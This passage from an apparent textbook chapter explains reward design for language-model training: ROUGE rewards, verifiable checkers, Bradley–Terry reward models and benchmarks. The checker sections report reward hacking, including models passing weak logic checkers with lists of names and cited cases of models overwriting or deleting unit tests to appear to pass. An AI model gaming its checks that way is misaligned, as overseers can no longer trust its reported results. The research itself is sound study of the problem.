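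Writing a better rule doesn't remove the risk entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected value of one while lowering that of the other. When the policy may be any probability distribution, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the functions is constant. Suppose a rule gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 3 instead of the intended 1, 0 and 2. The rule still ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives A has an expected reward of 1 under both the rule and the intended values. A policy that gives C 40% of the time and B otherwise has 1.2 under the rule but 0.8 under the intended values, so switching to it raises the rule's reward while lowering the intended one. The best policy under the rule is still the intended one, which always gives C. The theorem shows that some changes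 of policy are misleading, but doesn't establish whether training makes them.

### Measuring a good summary

Summaries are a harder case because no better rule is obvious. The usual metric, ROUGE, compares a summary with a reference written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps. If the reference is "air scatters blue light more than red light", the false sentence "air scatters red light more than blue light" scores 100% on ROUGE-1, because it contains exactly the same words, and 75% on ROUGE-L. The correct paraphrase "the atmosphere deflects short wavelengths most strongly" scores zero on both.

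Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as a reward. They trained three networks to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first was trained to imitate reference summaries, the second by policy gradient on ROUGE-L, starting from an imitation network, and the third on a mixture of both objectives. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which network had produced it.

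| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE reward raised both metrics but lowered both ratings, especially readability. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In", yet it scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation network's summary. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

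The third row shows that ROUGE, though harmful as the only objective, was useful alongside imitation, which kept the text fluent. Better metrics may help further. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for covering the important content and for logical consistency. In a test on 100 samples, people found its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier model, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Judging logical consistency also takes a trained classifier, so the reward was no longer purely hand-written.

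All this evidence concerns particular rules that failed. Nobody has proved that a good rule for summaries cannot exist, and a reward model is itself a program. The second premise is defensible only as the claim that nobody knows how to write such a program by hand.

### Recognising a good result

The ratings reported by Paulus and colleagues also support the third premise, since ordinary raters noticed faults that ROUGE had rewarded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) relied on the same ability for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it.

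However, people tend to notice only what they look for. The mixed network's summary of the Button article was quite readable, but it garbled a passage about two other drivers and described Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". The raters judged readability and relevance, but were not asked whether the summaries were true.

Judging is also not always easier than producing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites one study in which stronger models made errors that were harder to detect, and another in which models were worse at evaluating their own answers than at producing them on three of four question-answering tests. The judges were language models, but people face the same difficulty with a long argument in an unfamiliar field. The third premise is safest for results that a person can take in within a few minutes.

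### Answers that a program can check

Tasks with checkable answers are the strongest argument against replacing hand-written rewards. If a mathematics problem has a known numerical solution, a few lines of code can compare it with the model's answer, without human judgement during training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, on the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The model received the accuracy reward when its final answer, written in a specified place such as a box, matched the reference, or when its program passed the tests. It received the format reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over training, the model's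 accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a simple rule evidently measures enough of what people want for such problems.

DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because, it said, policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also require a lot of compute and complicate the pipeline.

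But R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, faults that neither reward measured. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added another hand-written reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Training can also focus too much on the format reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in mathematics training.

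No such patch was available for general helpfulness, so DeepSeek used learned rewards there. It trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to judge helpfulness and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit them. During this stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

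The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement for users. The helpfulness model learned from the preferences of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, which compared responses using ArenaHard's prompt format. Training therefore rewarded something close to what the test measures. Still, DeepSeek says that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

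### The division of labour in 2026

Recent recipes still divide tasks by how easily a program can check them, but their learned rewards have changed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For science and mathematics, it uses a language model to compare the answer with the reference. This method beat a purely rule-based matcher by an average of 2 percentage points in a 450-step test. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model generates written reasoning that compares the response with a fixed alternative, and its verdict is converted into an estimated probability that the response wins. Even for these tasks, hand-written conditions give zero reward to a response with invented citations or overconfident claims.

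*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek drops the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations.

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a language model judges the response against each criterion separately, and the verdicts are combined into one reward. For the question about the sky, the criteria might require the answer to mention scattering, contain no false statements and avoid unexplained terms. People can write the list by hand, but a trained network must decide whether the response meets it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026),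 a survey of rubrics, says they are also used on checkable tasks, for example to penalise spurious steps in a mathematical solution whose final answer is right. It also cites work in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards outperformed either alone.

### When checkers are wrong

Checkers make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much these matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two positions, one that training tolerates errors in the checker and the other that training amplifies the exploitation of those errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, largely reconciles the two by separating random errors from errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

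Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, regardless of anything else about the response. A wrong answer then earns $a$ on average and a correct one $1 - b$. Subtracting the group mean leaves only differences between responses, so on average the errors multiply the gradient by

$$(1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.7 times its size. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a second factor. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduces the first factor to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The formula doesn't fully explain the effect of flipped rewards, though, since a Llama model of similar size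 collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

Errors with a trigger behave differently. In another experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems had a flaw tied to the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it because the advantage was too small. Training can also reinforce a trigger only if the policy already produces it occasionally.

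Checkers used in practice reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, rules that match answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones: in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, often rejected because of a difference in notation or format. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results, tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, repeated attempts found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

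In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found models exploiting a weak checker in a logic task. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak checker tests only whether the output labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars and tests the output again, so a list of the old names fails but a genuine rule still passes. They trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. Midway through training, the copy trained with the weak checker began passing the weak test more often than the strict one, and this gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict checker.

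They also found such lists in the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, but none from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. The released models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the controlled training runs are better evidence that the checker caused these lists.

Zhang found a milder effect with unit tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding it in one set of runs for passing the original tests, about three per task, and in the other for passing about a hundred additional ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests, about 48% were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points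 lower than the others. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same errors, so the original tests seem to have rewarded honest mistakes without teaching the model to seek them. The experiment used small models and 400 training steps, so it is weak evidence about larger models trained for longer.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately weakened checkers and used an exact checker to measure the true reward of every response. In every repeated run, training on one checker that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker. Training on a second such checker lowered the true reward even further.

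Helff and colleagues also cite reports of models that could reach the checker itself and overwrote unit tests, deleted the checks inside them or ended a program early so that it appeared to pass. Models can game tests for instruction following too, because a program can confirm that a letter has three paragraphs but not that it serves its purpose. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that some developers therefore add a learned reward model or a language model that checks whether the response does what the user asked. One advantage of hand-written rewards is that a programmer can often repair the rule once someone finds the flaw, as with the renamed trains.

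### A proof, a program, a summary and a piece of advice

A hand-written reward works when someone can identify a property that a program can compute from the response and that ensures the result people want. How well a task meets this condition depends more on the form of the answer than on its subject.

A proof written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, comes closest. Software checks every step, so a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish the formal statement, though that statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs that reported 4,833 defects, including vacuous statements and statements that cannot be proved. The same proof in ordinary prose does not meet the condition, and DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

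Programs are easy to test because they can be run, but tests cover a limited number of inputs. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, it can pass by storing the right output for each. Testing more inputs reduces this problem but doesn't measure other qualities people want from code, such as being easy for the next programmer to understand.

A program can check a summary's length, or whether every name in it appears in the article. But whether the summary keeps what matters depends on what the reader needs, and no known formula captures that. Someone who has read the article can compare two summaries in minutes and check their claims against it, so human judgement is a practical substitute for a rule.

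The quality of advice is hard to measure directly. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job, the right answer depends on facts about that person, the consequences may take years to appear, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. A rater can say which of two answers seems wiser and clearer today. A reward fitted to such judgements measures how good advice looks to a rater, which is a proxy for how well it serves the person who follows it.

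## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

To fit a reward model, researchers collect many comparisons. Each one records a prompt, two responses and which one a person preferred. The fitted model gives a reward to any response, including ones that nobody has judged.

### What an annotator does

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts and documented the process in unusual detail. Their labellers first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down their interpretation of each, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post could easily miss. They then rated their confidence that one summary was better than the other on a nine-point scale. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, brevity and matching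 the style. The instructions gave no formula for trading one quality against another, so labellers learned to do this through practice and feedback.

Some of these trade-offs are hard. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worries that she will cry while shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14, and that her crying will offend her future mother-in-law. She is also struggling to organise her bridal party. One summary covered both the dress and the bridal party but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labellers preferred the first summary and three the second.

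Researchers ask people to compare outputs because people grade them inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early experiments when they asked for fine-grained scores. Two people who agree on which summary is better may still use a seven-point scale differently, but they can give the same answer to a comparison because it doesn't require a shared scale.

Comparisons can also be easier to learn from than numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward. They trained one reward model on the program's comparisons and another to predict the rewards themselves. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

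Both responses in a comparison can be wrong, and the model can still learn from which one is less wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook.

Most projects discard the strength of each preference before training. Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but training used only which response they preferred. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties and counted each one as half a win for each side.

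### From rankings to pairs

A labeller who ranks several responses produces many comparisons at once. Ranking C above A and A above B gives three: C over A, C over B, and A over B. Ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of four to nine responses, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

These pairs overlap because each response appears in $K-1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They solved this by processing all pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses. This also saves computing time, since the network processes each response only once.

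Ziegler and colleagues instead had labellers pick the best of four responses. This lets labellers judge more responses for each prompt they read, but leaves the order of the other three unknown.

### Quality control and agreement

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation project showed how comparisons can go wrong. Its models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labellers liked the results, perhaps because some of them looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor.

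Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their labellers closely. They recruited people through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers, discuss disagreements with them and dismiss the weakest. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, so the researchers could detect a drift in standards if the results changed.

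The usual measure of label quality is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time with two responses to choose from and 25% with four.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Responses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summaries, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% |
| First summaries, 2019 | Researchers with labellers | 4 | 46% |
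| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers with researchers | 2 | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 2 | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labellers with each other | 2 | 73% |

The closer supervision evidently worked, because in the 2020 project labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Agreement depended heavily on how difficult the comparison was. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a person and the other from a model. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one reader had missed, though discussion can also make people conform.

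Disagreement between labellers limits how well any reward model can predict one labeller's choice. Suppose that all comparisons are equally difficult and each labeller independently sides with the majority view with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If they agree 72% of the time, $q \approx 0.83$, so even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match one labeller only 83% of the time. If some comparisons are harder than others, the limit is lower at the same agreement rate.

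Collecting several labels per comparison reduces this noise. In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison, because the same budget then covered more comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To turn choices into rewards, we need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $s$ and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 to $s_1/(s_1 + s_2)$, so an item with three times the strength of another wins three times in four.

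The reward is the logarithm of the strength, so it can be any number, positive or negative. Substituting $s = e^r$ gives

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The middle expression is the softmax of two rewards, so here too the probability depends only on their difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

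Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the reward model, $y^+$ the preferred response in a comparison and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the observed choices is the product of their individual probabilities. This is the likelihood of the data, and fitting the model means finding the parameters that make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising a loss. Averaged over $N$ comparisons, the loss is

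$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^-)\bigr)$$

The data are fixed and do not depend on $\phi$, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient without the log-derivative trick. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two rewards in one comparison. The derivative of $\log \sigma(\Delta)$ is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, and by the chain rule the gradient of that comparison's loss is

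$$-\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y^+) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y^-)\bigr)$$

A step against this gradient raises the reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The weight $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice.

| Reward difference $\Delta$ | Predicted probability of the observed choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
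|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A comparison that the model already predicts confidently therefore changes it very little, while one that contradicts a confident prediction has nearly the full weight of 1. This makes learning efficient if the label is right, but a labeller's misclick can also get nearly full weight.

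Christiano and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, which never falls below 0.05. This reduces the weight of a surprising comparison from 0.88 to 0.60 when $\Delta = -2$, and from almost 1 to 0.04 when $\Delta = -6$. The fit therefore treats a choice that contradicts a very large difference as a probable mistake.

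### The example by hand

Suppose labellers compare the three explanations of why the sky is blue. The curt answer A beats the wrong answer B in three of four comparisons, and the clear answer C beats A in two of three. Nobody compares C with B. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set B's reward to 0.

The three wins for A push its reward up relative to B's with a weight of $1 - \sigma$ each, and B's one win pushes it down with a weight of $\sigma$. At the best fit the two balance:

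$$3\,(1 - \sigma) = \sigma, \quad \text{so} \quad \sigma = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so A's strength is three times B's and A's reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Likewise, C's strength is twice A's and therefore six times B's, so C's reward is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$.

| Pair | Observed wins | Fitted reward difference | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
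| A over B | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 3/4 |
| C over A | 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 2/3 |
| C over B | no comparisons | 1.79 | 6/7 |

The last row is a prediction about a pair that nobody compared, and it depends entirely on the assumption that each response has a single strength. If labellers had also compared C with B, there might have been no set of strengths that matched all three observed frequencies exactly, and the best fit would have been a compromise between them.

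Seven comparisons determine the rewards only loosely. The fitted values give an average loss of 0.594, and the hand-set rewards of 1, 0 and 2 from earlier sections give 0.599, so the two sets fit the data almost equally well. If B had won one more of its four comparisons with A, A's fitted reward would have been 0, the same as B's, and C's would have dropped to 0.69.

If A had won all four comparisons, no finite reward difference would have fit best, because a larger one would always have made the data more probable. The gap would have kept growing for as long as training went on. B's single win is the evidence that the gap is moderate. This may be part of the reason that removing doubtful labels tends not to help. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to omit, and that excluding less reliable labellers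 brought no improvement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), another study of summaries, likewise found that training the reward model on comparisons with varied levels of agreement led to better policies.

### The network

Real prompts have too many possible responses for a table of rewards, so a network has to compute the reward from the text. The usual starting point is a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. At every position in the text, such a model computes a long vector of numbers, and its final layer turns this vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, engineers remove the final layer and put in its place a much smaller one with a single output:

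$$r_\phi(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $h(x, y)$ is the vector at the last token of the response, and $w$ is a weight vector of the same length. $h(x, y)$ has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole response.

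The weights $w$ start at random, while the rest of the network starts with what it learned about language. Training then adjusts both. Liu, Shi and Sun note that adjusting only $w$ would be logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' vectors.

For each comparison, the program runs the same network on the prompt with each of the two responses. The loss again takes one line of code:

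```
loss = -logsigmoid(reward_preferred - reward_rejected).mean()
```

Lambert reports in *Reward Modeling* that most teams train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all rewards by a constant so that the human-written summaries had an average reward of zero, which does not change the predicted choices.

The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their policy with 175 billion, because it required much less computation and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

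Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

They also tested what this model had learned. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary, the model gave the edited version the higher reward 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When a summary swapped the roles of the people in the post, the model gave the original a higher reward 97.2% of the time. It did worse when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, choosing the better version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Although it was trained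 only on Reddit posts, it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

Some reward models are trained on correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the solution will reach the right answer, and its training requires only one right-or-wrong label per solution. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so its training requires a label for every step. Both are used mainly for mathematics and similar tasks.

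### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were the first to show that learning a reward from comparisons works with deep neural networks on complex tasks. The idea was older, and they credit several predecessors. Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, with people comparing whole trajectories. Their tasks were small, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson and colleagues (2012) used comparisons of short segments instead, but tested their method with simulated answers. Knox and Stone's TAMER system learned a reward from human feedback in tasks simple enough to master quickly.

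The 2017 system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in its environment and trained by policy gradient on the predicted reward. Software cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the clip in which better things happened. A reward network trained on all the comparisons so far and sent its updated predictions back to the policy. The network predicted a reward for each step, and the sum of these rewards over a clip replaced the single reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

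Because the clips were short, people needed only three to five seconds for a typical comparison. The project used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time. The software trained several reward networks and picked the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

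On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Training with 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward worked slightly better than training on the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more guidance along the way, because it was high for any behaviour that usually led to success.

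The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy improved substantially in most of them, but in Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training the same algorithm on the game's own points. An untrained policy rarely passes another car by chance, and the labellers rewarded any progress towards doing so. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

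The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, that learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. No one had a reward function for backflips, and writing one by hand would have been difficult. The researchers taught Hopper with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg.

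One experiment showed that the timing of the comparisons matters. When the reward network learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning, policies trained on its predictions sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to long volleys that repeated the same movements endlessly. The early clips came from an unskilled policy, so the network captured only part of the true reward, and no new comparisons corrected it as the policy changed.

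This problem is milder in language models. Ziegler and colleagues compared reward models updated with fresh comparisons during training with ones trained only on comparisons of the original model's text. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time, but for simple style changes there was no clear difference. Lambert recommends comparing responses from recent versions of the model being trained, because writing style differs between model families.

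### Machines that compare

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, gives six weeks as a typical delivery period, and estimates that millions of dollars' worth of data probably never contributes to a final model. Many teams therefore use a language model to compare the two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, which researchers call AI feedback. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gave the judging model written principles to apply. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI comparisons the leading laboratories now use.

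Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and AI comparisons in what was, to their knowledge, the largest curated collection so far. They assembled 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained their reward models on a selection of 26 million. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could get help from language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled many more comparisons, prompted with similar examples that people had already labelled.

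This went on for eight rounds, each focused on the reward model's weak points. Let $p$ be the probability the model gave to the choice a person had made in a comparison. The software looked for up to eight similar comparisons if $p$ was 0.5 or less, and about $8(1-p)$ otherwise. The factor $1-p$ is also the comparison's weight in the gradient, so the comparisons the model predicted worst both changed it most and had the most influence on which data came next. The rounds produced about a million comparisons. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest without human help.

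Other projects have changed the form of the judge. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts current reward models into three families. Scalar models, described above, output one number. Prompted judges are general language models that compare two responses without special training. Generative reward models are trained to write a good assessment before giving a verdict. Writing the assessment takes time, which *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tries to reduce by replacing the text with a compressed internal representation.

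Many judges now use rubrics. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself applies the rubrics, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) cites earlier work that takes the same approach.

Human comparisons can still determine what a rubric contains. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a language model to write a rubric for each research question. A second model scores two reports on each criterion, and each report's total is the weighted sum of its scores. The rubric writer is rewarded when the report people preferred has the higher total. Two other rewards, for correct format and general quality, do not depend on human comparisons.

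Rubrics can also leave out what matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions and had three strong judges from other model families check the results. When a weak judge was used in training, much of the improvement disappeared under the stronger judges. For example, the weak judge had given full credit to responses that met only half of a two-part criterion. Even with strong judges, the rubrics favoured responses that were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

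### How accurate reward models are

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher reward. The first widely used test, RewardBench, covers chat, safety and reasoning. The best models tested by Liu and colleagues reach 95% on it, but this overstates their quality, because raising accuracy on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests. Test questions can also leak into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of one popular training set had to remove 4,957 comparisons that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

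*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. In a section on ties, several answers are equally good, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. There the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

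Two other tests focus on plausible-sounding errors. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model detects subtle mistakes without being influenced by polished style. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), JudgeBench contains 620 pairs of responses to difficult questions and tests whether the model can identify the factually or logically correct response. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues and from *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model a written procedure for judging.

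| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 64.9% | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Scalar | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Generative | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Scalar | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skill-RM, 27 billion | Generative | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM, 122 billion | Generative | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |

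The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss, yet it nearly matches a judge with more than three times as many parameters that reasons before giving its verdict. This suggests that better comparison data can help as much as a more elaborate design. Liu and colleagues also found that modifying the loss function had not improved an earlier Skywork model. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the newer model's result on RewardBench 2, because most of the benchmark's prompts had not been published before. Reasoning seems to help most on JudgeBench, where the largest judge is clearly ahead.

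Progress has been fastest on the comparisons that used to mislead reward models. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters was right 42.1% of the time. This is worse than guessing and suggests that the model favored style over substance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an accuracy of 93.5% for the best version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

Reward models do much worse on some tasks than their averages suggest. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model is right 96.7% of the time on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u", which a few lines of code could check perfectly. Long documents are also difficult. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which uses pairs of research reports, an older 8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences chose the better report only 38.75% of the time.

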